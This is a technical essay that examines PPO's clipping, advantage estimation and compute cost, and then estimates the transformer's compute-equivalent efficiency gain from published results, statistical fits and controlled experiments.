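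The new β applies only to the next batch, so a single update can overshoot. Schulman and colleagues report that this was rare and that β adjusted quickly whatever its starting value. The penalty did worse than clipping in their tests, and "PPO" now usually means the clipped version.

### Estimating the advantage

Both versions need an estimate of A for every action. The one-step estimate from the first section, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current one, depends heavily on the value network, so errors in its value for the next state carry over into the estimate. The alternative is to add up all the discounted rewards that followed the action and subtract the value of the state in which the action was taken. Errors in the value network then do not bias the update, but the total also includes the luck and the consequences of every later action,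 so it varies widely from one attempt to the next.

PPO uses a compromise, generalized advantage estimation, from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Write δ_t for the one-step estimate at time t. The compromise is

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_(t+1) + (γλ)²δ_(t+2) + …,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0 only the one-step estimate is left. With λ = 1 the intermediate values cancel, leaving the full sum of discounted rewards minus V(s_t). The PPO paper uses λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, so the weight on each later term is 0.94 times the one before it and halves about every 11 steps. If the first one-step estimate is 2.88, as in the earlier example, and the next two are −1 and 0.5, they add up to 2.88 − 0.94 + 0.44 = 2.38. The action still looks good, but less so than it did at first.

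PPO collects experience in segments of fixed length and cuts off the advantage estimator's sum at the end of each segment. Döring and colleagues found a side effect that others had overlooked. The estimator is a weighted average of estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. Cutting the sum short gives the longest available estimate all the remaining weight. Five steps before the end of a segment, with λ = 0.95, the five-step estimate has 81 per cent of the weight, compared with 4 per cent in the untruncated formula. A simple correction to the weights substantially improved results on Lunar Lander, a game where the reward at the end of the episode matters a great deal.

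### The full loop

The value network learns at the same time, by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and target values computed from the observed rewards. If the policy and the value function share a network, PPO trains both with one objective:

clipped objective − c₁ · (value error)² + c₂ · entropy.

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. For two actions, it is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.33 when the split is 90 to 10. The entropy term slightly favors a more even spread, which helps the agent keep trying different actions and not settle too early. In the Atari tests, c₁ was 1 and c₂ was 0.01. In the main tests on simulated robots, the policy and the value function had separate networks and there was no entropy term.

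One round of PPO has four stages:

1. Each of N actors runs the current policy in its own copy of the environment for T steps.
2. The algorithm records the old probabilities and estimates the advantages for all N × T steps.
3. It shuffles the steps, divides them into minibatches and makes one gradient update on each. A pass through the whole batch is an epoch, and the algorithm makes K of them.
4. It discards the batch, and the updated policy becomes the old policy for the next round.

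On Atari, 8 actors took 128 steps each, for a batch of 1,024 steps. With minibatches of 256 and three epochs, PPO made 12 updates from each batch. On the main robot tasks, it used batches of 2,048 steps, minibatches of 64 and ten epochs, so it made 320 updates from each batch.

Döring and colleagues give a theoretical account of why this reuse can help, and of when it stops helping. They ignore the connection with TRPO and treat PPO as an ordinary policy gradient step followed by steps whose directions are increasingly wrong. They prove that the error in the direction is at most proportional to the distance between the current parameters and those that collected the batch. For a simplified version with exact gradients, C batches, m steps per batch and a small step size η, the smallest squared gradient reached in training is at most

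2Δ/(ηCm) + η²(m − 1)(2m − 1)R²G²/6,

where Δ is the initial distance from the best possible return and R and G are constants of the problem. The first part shrinks as m grows, because more steps per batch mean more progress. The second part is zero at m = 1 and grows roughly with m², because the later steps rely on stale data. Some reuse therefore improves the bound when η is small, and too much makes it worse.

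The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the ratio is clipped on both sides regardless of the advantage's sign, but PPO does not clip this way. A bound also may not reflect how well the algorithm performs. Still, the theorem explains PPO's design more directly than the link with TRPO, which is mostly an analogy.

### The cost of an update

TRPO never forms the full Fisher matrix, and a count of the work per batch does not match the claim, often made in papers, that PPO avoids TRPO's heavy computation. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, for instance, says that TRPO has to compute the Fisher matrix, which takes a lot of computation for large networks.

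*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) ran TRPO and PPO with 2,048 steps per batch. TRPO used ten conjugate gradient iterations, with the Fisher matrix estimated from a tenth of the data, and PPO used ten epochs. The unit in this table is one gradient of the policy objective over the full batch.

| | TRPO, Fisher products on all data | TRPO, Fisher products on a tenth | PPO |
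|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradients | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Fisher products | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 2 | 10 |
| Policy updates, with minibatches of 64 | 1 | 1 | 320 |

The table leaves out TRPO's line search. Each trial step needs a forward pass but no gradient, so it takes about a third of a unit, and the maximum of ten trials in these settings would add about three units. The table also leaves out the value network, which both algorithms trained for ten epochs.

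PPO therefore does about as much arithmetic per batch as the simplest form of TRPO, and two to five times as much as TRPO with the subsampling recommended in the 2015 TRPO paper. According to that paper, a TRPO step takes only slightly more computation than the gradient. The comparison changes little with network size, because the computation for a Fisher product grows along with that for a gradient. PPO also requires more sequential work, with 320 updates that must run one after another, compared with about a dozen passes and the line search for TRPO.

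PPO takes many rough steps instead of one carefully calculated step. It uses ten times as much computation to learn from each batch as a plain policy gradient method, which makes one update per batch. If PPO reaches a given score with less total computation, it must need fewer batches, and we can't determine that from the computation per update.

### What became simpler

PPO most clearly simplified the code. It is a first-order method, which uses gradients but no information about curvature. It needs no conjugate gradients, Fisher-vector products or line search, and it works with Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks. Schulman and colleagues say that changing a few lines can turn a plain policy gradient program into PPO.

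PPO also works with more kinds of network than TRPO. According to the 2017 PPO paper, TRPO is incompatible with networks that share parameters between the policy and the value function, and with networks that contain noise, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The paper does not explain why. Sharing parameters is likely a problem because TRPO derives its step from a constraint on the policy alone, so it has no natural way to include the value function's error. Dropout likely causes trouble because it changes the policy's output at random, so the measured divergence no longer shows how much the update changed the policy.

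PPO lets the policy and the value function share layers by adding the value error to its objective. Sharing is useful when the input is an image, because the layers that locate an enemy on the screen can serve both. Dropout would also make PPO's ratios noisy, but its updates do not depend on solving an exact constraint.

### Why clipping does not guarantee a trust region

TRPO enforces a trust region, the region in which it relies on its surrogate, by testing each step before accepting it. PPO has no such test. At the start of every round, the new and old policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the first step is therefore the same as a step on the unclipped surrogate, and its length depends on the optimiser and the steepness of the objective. A large enough step could raise an action's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, giving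 a ratio of 1.8, far outside the clipping range, before clipping had any effect.

*A2C is a special case of PPO* (Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2022) showed this in an extreme case. A2C is a plain policy gradient method that makes one update per batch. If PPO also makes only one update per batch, r is 1 at that update, so the gradient of rA equals the gradient of A · log π(a|s) and PPO becomes A2C. With the other settings matched, the two programs produced exactly the same models.

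Clipping does not bring a policy back after it has gone too far. A good action at r = 1.8 drops out of the gradient, so its own gradient no longer pulls the ratio in either direction, and *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) identifies this as an inherent flaw. Other actions in the batch still affect the shared parameters and may push the ratio further out. Momentum may do the same, because it carries earlier gradients into later steps. Wang and colleagues proved that a small step moves a clipped ratio further away whenever the overall gradient points in a similar direction to that action's own gradient. In a million samples from benchmark tasks, this condition held in 25 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on the task. On almost all the tasks, some ratios exceeded 4, although the upper end of the clipping range was 1.2.

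A ratio within the range does not guarantee a small KL divergence, because r only measures the change in probability of the action the agent took. Suppose the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the agent takes the first. If the new probabilities are 0.4, 0.599 and 0.001, r is exactly 1, but the KL divergence is about 1.5, or about 150 times the limit used in the original TRPO experiments. As the third probability approaches zero, the divergence grows without bound.

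In practice PPO often stays close to the old policy anyway. The PPO paper reports a KL divergence of about 0.02 for the first update on a simulated hopping robot. Engstrom and colleagues tracked PPO and TRPO during training on a simulated humanoid, using the best settings they had found for each. The largest ratios rose well above 1.2 for both algorithms, but the average KL divergence stayed within bounds. This fits the remark in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) that, according to earlier work, clipping can implicitly enforce a trust region if the step size is right.

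Wang and colleagues proposed a more direct fix. Their version measures the KL divergence and, when it exceeds a limit, reverses the incentive so that the gradient pulls the policy back. In ordinary PPO, how far the policy moves depends partly on the learning rate and the number of epochs. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that this is one reason PPO is so sensitive to such settings.

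## Compute savings estimated from published results

Estimating a compute-equivalent gain takes the least compute when it relies on published results for networks that others have already trained. For the transformer, these results imply gains of about 3 to 60, depending on the older system and the method of comparison. They provide no usable figure for PPO.

### The translation results of 2017

In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues listed translation scores and estimated training compute for their own models and for earlier systems. The scores come from two standard tests, English to German and English to French. The base transformer had 65 million parameters and trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs. The larger "big" transformer had 213 million parameters and trained for three and a half days.

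Among the older systems, GNMT (Google's 2016 translation network) and Deep-Att were deep recurrent networks. MoE, or mixture of experts, added very large layers to a recurrent network and used only a small part of them for each input. ConvS2S was convolutional. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. Each ratio in the table below is a system's compute divided by that of the base transformer for German or the big transformer for French.

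| System | German BLEU | German FLOP | Ratio to base | French BLEU | French FLOP | Ratio to big |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Att | – | – | – | 39.2 | 1.0 × 10^20 | 4.3 |
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 7.0 | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 6.1 |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 2.9 | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 6.5 |
| MoE | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 6.1 | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 5.2 |
| Deep-Att ensemble | – | – | – | 40.4 | 8.0 × 10^20 | 35 |
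| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 55 | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 48 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 23 | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 52 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 1 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 0.14 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 7.0 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 1 |

On German translation, the base transformer beat every earlier system, using a seventh of the training compute of GNMT and about a fifty-fifth of that of the GNMT ensemble. On French, the base model scored below all the others, so the savings can only be estimated from the big model. It used about a sixth of the training compute of GNMT and about a forty-eighth of that of the GNMT ensemble.

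"Attention Is All You Need" reports two different French scores for the big model, 41.8 in the abstract and table and 41.0 in the discussion of the results. If 41.0 were right, the GNMT and ConvS2S ensembles would both have scored higher than the transformer, and the ratios of 48 and 52 would no longer be savings at equal quality.

### Single networks and ensembles

Each ensemble took about eight times as much compute to train as a single network of the same type. Comparing against the GNMT ensemble instead of a single GNMT network therefore raises the estimated gain from 7 to 55 times on German and from 6 to 48 times on French, and neither comparison is quite fair.

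The comparison with a single GNMT network probably understates the gain, because the base transformer used less compute and also scored 2.7 BLEU points higher on German. Raising scores at this level takes a lot of compute. The big transformer used seven times as much as the base model to score another 1.1 points higher.

The comparison with an ensemble probably overstates the gain, because averaging several networks is an inefficient way to improve quality. The GNMT ensemble gained 1.7 points on German for eight times the compute, and MoE came within 0.3 points of that ensemble with a ninth of its compute. The compute-equivalent gain is defined by how much compute the old methods need when used well, and a laboratory without the transformer could probably have made better use of the ensemble's compute. MoE is therefore the more sensible comparison for German, and it implies a gain of sixfold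 or more.

Dropping recurrence may explain part of the transformer's compute saving on German, but the French results don't fit that explanation. ConvS2S, which had already dropped recurrence, used only 2.9 times as much training compute as the base transformer on German, though it scored two points lower. On French it used slightly more than GNMT, which is recurrent.

All these ratios reflect the combined effect of architecture and training techniques. The base transformer also used dropout and label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less certain of the correct word. In the paper's tests on German, removing dropout lowered the translation score by 1.2 points, and removing label smoothing lowered it by 0.5. Vaswani and colleagues also averaged the parameters from the last few saved copies of each model. None of these techniques depends on self-attention. Only experiments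 that apply the same techniques to both types of network, such as those on LSTMs and transformers in the next section, can isolate the effect of the architecture.

### Chip time in place of FLOP

The costs in the table are not counts of operations. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the training time by the number of GPUs and by an estimate of the speed each type of GPU could sustain, from 2.8 trillion FLOP per second for the K80 to 9.5 trillion for the P100s that they used themselves. For the base model this gives

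43,200 seconds × 8 GPUs × 9.5 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP.

The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives a much lower figure than the published estimate. Each training step used about 25,000 source tokens, which pass through the encoder, and about 25,000 target tokens, which pass through the decoder, so each parameter handled roughly 25,000 tokens per step. Over 100,000 steps, that is 2.5 billion tokens. Multiplying by six and by the base model's 65 million parameters gives about 1.0 × 10^18 FLOP, about 30 per cent of the published estimate. The same count for the big model gives about 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, or 42 per cent of its published estimate.

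The table therefore compares chip time, adjusted for the speed of the chip. The sevenfold saving over GNMT is a saving in arithmetic only if GNMT's chips were about as busy as the transformer's, and they may not have been. Appleyard and colleagues had shown that how busy a chip is when running an LSTM depends heavily on the code. If GNMT's chips were idle more often, part of the saving came from parallelism rather than from doing less arithmetic, and the compute-equivalent gain in FLOP would be smaller than 7. A laboratory that pays for chips by the hour saves the same money either way.

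### Stopping at equal quality

The table compares finished training runs, although the transformer passed some of the older scores well before the end. Hernandez and Brown corrected for this in 2020 with readings from the transformer's learning curves, which they got from Niki Parmar, one of its designers. On the French test, the base transformer matched a 2014 "sequence-to-sequence" network about 20 per cent of the way through training, or after roughly two and a half hours. An earlier OpenAI analysis had put the older network's training at 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP, so the gain is

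4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 61.

They made the same calculation for the single GNMT network, which the transformer matched after 68 per cent of its run:

1.4 × 10^20 / (0.68 × 2.3 × 10^19) ≈ 9.

Their appendix attributes the 68 per cent to the base model but uses the big model's compute. This is presumably a mistake, since the base model never reached GNMT's score on French. Counting only the training needed to match GNMT's quality raises the estimated gain over GNMT from a factor of 6 to a factor of 9.

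The 61-fold saving reflects three years of research, so only part of it is due to the transformer. The 2014 network was an LSTM encoder and decoder without attention, and by 2017 attention between the decoder and the encoder was standard in recurrent translation systems. The ninefold gain over GNMT is a better guide to what the transformer added. Dividing 61 by 9 does not give the contribution of the earlier research, because the two figures are for different translation scores and the gain can change with the target score.

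A point in the middle of a learning curve also depends on the schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Many of Hernandez and Brown's image classifiers reached the target accuracy at exactly the 31st pass through the data, just when the learning rate dropped tenfold. A smoother schedule often increased the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. The transformer's learning rate fell gradually after the first 4,000 steps, so its curve should have no sudden jump caused by a rate cut. But nobody had tuned the transformer to reach the 2014 score as early as possible, and a run designed for that might have needed less compute.

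Their calculations also count only the final training run. According to a note in the transformer paper, Parmar tuned and evaluated "countless model variants" beforehand. The calculations leave out similar work on the older systems too, so it is hard to know which systems the omission favors.

### A statistical estimate from 230 language models

Only a few translation systems can be compared. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to estimate the transformer's gain from many more models. They gathered data on more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and their own evaluations of 25 models. About 230 of these, from 2012 to 2023, had the necessary information: a score on one of three standard collections of English text, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data.

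The method starts from the Chinchilla formula, which predicts loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. Ho and colleagues generally left out the floor, because their data could not determine it well. They then assumed that better algorithms make each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass:

N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀)),

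where Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. With b = 0.69, for example, a billion tokens would be worth two billion a year later. To isolate the transformer, they added a factor τ, so that the predicted loss is

L = τ · (A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β).

τ is a constant between 0 and 1 for transformers and equals 1 for every other network. A program fits all the constants to the published scores. The data contain 103 transformers and 127 other networks, most of them recurrent.

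Ho and colleagues turned τ into a compute-equivalent gain by comparing the predicted losses of a transformer and another network with the same N and D, then calculating what change in N and D would produce the same difference. They repeated the calculation on 100 random resamples of the data to get a median and an interval. The results changed between the first preprint and the version they presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024.

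| | First preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in loss from the transformer | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Gain at 10^25 FLOP | 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) | 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5) |
| Gain at 10^22 FLOP | 6.6 (95% interval 3.2 to 28.2) | 8.4 (90% interval 4.2 to 19.5) |

The later intervals are narrower partly because they are 90 per cent intervals, so the narrowing is not clear evidence of a more precise estimate. The conclusion of the NeurIPS version still gives the gain as between 3 and 46, which matches the preprint's interval rather than the one reported elsewhere in that version.

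A 5.4 per cent reduction in loss becomes a ninefold compute saving because loss falls very slowly with compute in this fit. A gain of 9.6 implies that loss is roughly proportional to C^(−0.025). With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of −0.05, the same reduction would give only about a threefold saving. The estimated saving therefore depends at least as much on the slope of the curve as on the measured difference between the two kinds of network.

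The equation also limits what the method can find. Because τ multiplies the whole loss by the same constant at every scale, transformers and recurrent networks share the same exponents, and the estimated gain can hardly vary with compute. It rises only from 8.4 to 9.6 over a thousandfold increase. If transformers have a steeper curve, this method will miss most of the effect. Ho and colleagues tested versions in which the exponents change over time, but these predicted the scores of held-out models about as well as their preferred version, so the data could not settle the question. The estimate at 10^25 FLOP is also a long extrapolation for recurrent networks, since nobody trained one with close to that much compute.

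The method also doesn't control for context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use when it makes a prediction. Kaplan and colleagues had found that transformers make better use of long contexts than LSTMs. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that tests with more than 1,000 tokens of context might show a larger gain.

### The transformer's share of nine years of progress

Ho and colleagues used their estimate to ask how much of all the algorithmic progress in language models came from the transformer. They put the total gain between 2014 and 2023 at about 22,000, which they round to 20,000 for this purpose. Separate gains multiply, so the calculation uses logarithms:

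log(9.6) / log(20,000) ≈ 2.26 / 9.90 ≈ 0.23.

The transformer accounts for 23 per cent, or about two of the nine years. The 20,000-fold gain is the product of a 9.6-fold gain from the transformer and a roughly 2,100-fold gain from everything else. The 90 per cent interval for the transformer's gain, 4.3-fold to 34.5-fold, gives a share of 15 to 36 per cent.

The denominator, the total gain, is at least as uncertain as the numerator. The figure of 22,000 comes from assuming that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every seven and a half months for nine years. No comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000. The seven and a half months is a median across many versions of the formula. The NeurIPS paper's preferred version gives 6.1 months, which would make the total about 210,000 and the transformer's share 18 per cent.

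The share could also be too low, because the transformer may have helped researchers to use more compute. Ho and colleagues divided the improvement from a 2016 LSTM to a 2018 transformer among its possible causes using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The larger number of parameters accounted for about 83 per cent of the improvement, and more efficient use of data for about 18 per cent (the figures are rounded). If the larger network was practical only because a transformer trains in parallel, some of that 83 per cent belongs to the transformer, but a formula that treats the parameter count N as an independent input cannot show this.

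### When better algorithms and bigger budgets arrive together

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that new algorithms and larger training runs often appeared at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the problem is more fundamental, because the equation assumes that everyone who publishes in a given year has equally good algorithms. Some laboratories have better algorithms than others, the data do not record which, and the quality of a laboratory's algorithms probably affects how much data and compute it chooses to use.

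If the laboratories with the best algorithms also train on the most data, the fit attributes some of the benefit of their algorithms to data, because it accounts for dataset size but not for differences in algorithms between laboratories. It therefore overestimates the value of extra data and underestimates algorithmic progress. The opposite bias arises if laboratories with better algorithms train on less data because they need less to beat their rivals. Large datasets then look less useful than they are, and the fit attributes too much of the improvement over time to algorithms.

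Whitfill proves this for a simplified version of the equation that contains only data. In that version, the rate of progress is the yearly improvement in log loss divided by β, the exponent on data, so underestimating β makes progress look too fast. β is estimated at about 0.37 from experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, but at about 0.04 from the fit to published models. Taken at face value, the lower estimate would overstate the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. Whitfill cautions that the two values could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

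Whitfill also simulated the problem with the real publication dates and dataset sizes, setting the algorithms to improve by 45 per cent a year. The fit estimated only 16.5 per cent a year when the correlation between hidden quality and the log of dataset size was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much the hidden quality varies, which Whitfill had to assume, but they show that a moderate correlation in either direction can bias the estimate severely. Ho later described the argument as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

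Because growth compounds, if the true rate were a ninth of the estimate for both parameters and data, a 22,000-fold gain over nine years would shrink to about threefold. The gain from the transformer would also shrink, because the same flat curve is used to convert its 5.4 per cent reduction in loss into compute. The 23 per cent share is less sensitive to an error in the slope, which affects both logarithms and partly cancels out.

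Whitfill's paper concerns the yearly trend, but a similar objection applies to the transformer factor. Laboratories that adopted the transformer may also have had better optimisers, cleaner text or more skilled engineers than laboratories that kept using LSTMs. The fit would then attribute those advantages to the transformer. Ho and colleagues tried to check their results by fitting the equation to only the networks that weren't transformers, but the halved dataset was too small to give a meaningful rate of progress. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding an event that changed laboratories' compute but not their algorithms.

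### Better text

Some apparent algorithmic progress may come from better training text. Ho and colleagues count the tokens in each training set but don't measure their quality, so they count any gain in learning per token as algorithmic progress, whatever its cause. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued from experience in the field that few recent algorithmic changes had a massive effect and that most mattered far less than better data.

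Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea with controlled training runs. They took one public model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different collections of text are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a gain of 12.0, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a gain of 3.7.

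Multiplying the two gains would give 44-fold, but Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. The new recipe gives a 3.7-fold gain on its own but adds only about a quarter on top of the new text. How much credit data deserves therefore depends on which improvement comes first, though the text accounts for the larger part in either order.

Patel and Han are cautious about applying their result to larger models. A small network has little capacity and benefits greatly from carefully selected text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think research on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable, running out of memory or becoming too slow. Experiments of up to 10^19 FLOP would capture little of this benefit. All their runs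 used a context length of 2,048 tokens, so the results also exclude any advantage at longer contexts.

Their oldest recipe is GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so the experiment cannot measure the step from LSTMs. It is still relevant to the 23 per cent, because if much of the 20,000-fold gain came from better text, the gain from algorithms is smaller and the transformer's share of it is larger. However, the 9.6-fold gain could itself be too high, because the transformers in the data are newer on average and may have trained on better text. The yearly trend in the equation accounts for steady improvements in text quality, but not for a sudden improvement that arrived along with the transformer.

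### Reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, the closest equivalent is Dorner (2021), *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, which used the training curves in published papers to compare how many interactions with the environment different algorithms needed to reach a given score. Sample efficiency doubled about every 10 to 18 months on Atari games. On simulated control tasks, it doubled every 5 to 24 months when the agent received the state of the system directly, and every 4 to 9 months when it had to work from images. The ranges reflect differences between tasks and target scores. At the Atari rates, five years of progress would reduce the interactions needed by a factor of 10 to 64.

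These doubling times describe a trend across many algorithms, so no part of the improvement can be attributed to PPO in particular. PPO may even have contributed little to it. According to the summary by Ho and colleagues, Dorner attributes the progress to factors such as better off-policy learning (learning from experience that other policies collected), learned models of the environment, additional training objectives and deliberate tuning for sample efficiency. PPO, by contrast, discards each batch after a few passes and learns no model of its environment.

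The study also measures interactions and not compute, so its doubling times cannot be converted into compute-equivalent gains.

Hernandez and Brown give two compute savings for game-playing systems, but neither compares PPO with an alternative. AlphaZero matched its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, at Go with about an eighth of the compute, and both systems rely on tree search. In the video game Dota 2, OpenAI retrained its system from scratch and reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute. OpenAI trained both versions with PPO, so the saving must have come from elsewhere. Some of it came from not having to adapt to rule changes, which the game's developers had made about every two weeks during the original ten months of training.

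In 2017, Schulman and colleagues benchmarked PPO by comparing scores after a fixed number of environment interactions, and did not report FLOP. Estimating a compute-equivalent gain from such results would require the full learning curves of PPO and the competing algorithms, the FLOP each uses per interaction, and the compute needed to run the environment.

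## Controlled experiments on the transformer

The translation systems that Vaswani and colleagues compared in 2017 differed in architecture, training techniques and code. Later experiments held more of these factors constant. In translation, the transformer no longer saved FLOP once a recurrent network was trained with the same techniques. In language modelling, very small transformers needed roughly 6 to 30 times less compute than LSTMs, and extrapolating to large models gives a reduction by a factor in the hundreds.

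### A recurrent translator with the transformer's techniques

Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, rebuilt Google's recurrent translator, GNMT, with techniques borrowed from newer systems. Two of the transformer's designers worked on the paper, so the comparison was probably fair to the transformer. The new network, RNMT+, had six LSTM layers in its encoder, each of which read the sentence in both directions, and eight in its decoder. It normalised the numbers inside each LSTM cell and used four attention heads between decoder and encoder, where GNMT had one. It trained with dropout, label smoothing and a learning rate that rose before it fell. Training was also synchronous, so all the GPUs finished their share of a batch before the parameters changed, whereas GNMT's GPUs had sent updates independently.

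Chen and colleagues trained RNMT+ and the transformers using the same software and data. The table gives each model's training time multiplied by the number of GPUs, which was 32 for RNMT+ and 16 for the transformers. The last column gives the FLOP for one forward pass over a pair of 50-token sentences.

| Model | German BLEU | German GPU-hours | French BLEU | French GPU-hours | Forward FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
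| Transformer, base | 27.26 | 272 | 39.43 | 1,440 | 6.2 billion |
| Transformer, big | 27.94 | 768 | 40.73 | 1,920 | 31.2 billion |
| RNMT+ | 28.49 | 1,280 | 41.00 | 3,840 | 28.1 billion |

RNMT+ scored higher than the big transformer on both tests, but it used about 1.7 times as many GPU-hours on German and twice as many on French. On German, RNMT+ beat GNMT by 3.8 points while still using recurrence, and the big transformer beat GNMT by 3.3.

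The comparison changes when compute is measured in FLOP. RNMT+ does about 10 per cent less arithmetic per sentence pair than the big transformer, and on German it converged after 24.6 passes through the data, against 26.9. It therefore used about 18 per cent fewer FLOP on German and reached a better score. On French it used about 8 per cent fewer. The big transformer's compute-equivalent gain over RNMT+ was therefore slightly below 1.

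The transformer's advantage was that it made fuller use of the chips. Each GPU processed 50 sentence pairs a second with the big transformer and 30 with RNMT+, or 1.6 and 0.8 trillion forward FLOP per second. The lower rate is expected for a recurrent network, whose steps must run in order, and it supports the suspicion that part of the transformer's saving over GNMT in 2017 was in chip time rather than arithmetic. Chen and colleagues compensated by using twice as many GPUs for RNMT+, so it took no longer to train than the big transformer.

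The experiment includes only one size of RNMT+. The base transformer scored 1.2 points lower than RNMT+ on German with about a third of the FLOP, but without a smaller RNMT+, the results don't show which design was better at that amount of compute. RNMT+ may also have received more tuning, since it was the paper's own proposal and the transformer was trained with a public recipe.

Chen and colleagues removed the techniques one at a time from the French models to see which mattered. Without label smoothing, RNMT+ lost 0.7 points and the big transformer lost 0.2. With a single attention head, RNMT+ lost 0.6 and the transformer lost 0.9. Without synchronous training, RNMT+ lost 1.3 and the transformer's training became unstable. Neither network would train without layer normalisation. Some of the 2017 transformer's improvement over GNMT therefore came from techniques that recurrent networks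 could also use, rather than from self-attention.

Credit for those improvements is harder to assign. Label smoothing and layer normalisation were older than the transformer, but multi-head attention came from the transformer paper. A historian might count RNMT+ as partly a product of the transformer, but someone studying the effect of replacing recurrence with self-attention should not.

The paper also tested combinations of the two designs. A transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 41.12 on French, slightly more than either pure design, while a recurrent encoder with a transformer decoder scored 39.92. Self-attention seems to have been more useful for reading the source sentence than for writing the translation. With a recurrent decoder, encoders that combined both kinds of layer scored about 41.7.

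### Later tokens in a long context

Sentences in translation tests are rarely longer than a few dozen tokens, so self-attention's direct connections can't help much. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers as language models on passages of 1,024 tokens, measuring the loss at each position. LSTMs predicted the early tokens about as well as transformers did, but their predictions stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens of context, while the transformers' predictions kept improving to the end of the passage.

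The size of the transformer's lead therefore depends on the length of the test texts. Kaplan and colleagues matched the networks by parameter count, not compute, so their comparison doesn't provide an estimate of the compute-equivalent gain. It does offer a possible reason for the tie in translation, because an LSTM still keeps up at 50 tokens.

### Small language models from LSTM to transformer

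In 2020, Hernandez and Brown suggested using scaling laws to estimate how much compute an older model would need to match a newer one, when the actual training run would cost too much. Gundlach and colleagues did this for the LSTM. They published their results in 2025 and changed many of the numbers in a 2026 revision.

They trained three kinds of network on C4, a large collection of web text, in sequences of 128 tokens:

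- a modern transformer, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters
- a "Retro" transformer, which reverts four components to roughly their 2017 form
- an LSTM with a single layer, with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters.

Each network trained on 40 tokens per parameter. For each design, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at 11 widths, in short runs with 5 per cent of the usual data, and fitted a curve that gave the best rate for every size. The LSTM's other settings came mostly from a 2017 study by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom that had carefully tuned LSTM language models. Gundlach and colleagues made one important change, which was to switch off dropout. Dropout helps when a network trains on the same small dataset many times, but here it raised the loss of a small test LSTM from 5.9 to 6.5. They also tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than one layer at every scale.

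The curves are power laws fitted to the lowest loss that each design reached at each level of compute from 10^16 FLOP upwards, after subtracting 1.9 for the irreducible loss.

| Network | Coefficient | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

At a loss of 5.3 (3.4 above the floor), the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. At a loss of 4.4 (2.5 above the floor), it needed 29 times as much. Part of the 7.9-fold difference comes from improvements made after 2017. The Retro transformer, which is roughly the 2017 type, needed 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one, so the LSTM needed about 5.9 times as much as the Retro transformer.

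These are poor language models by modern standards. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 0.5 per cent, and a loss of 4.4 to about 1.2 per cent.

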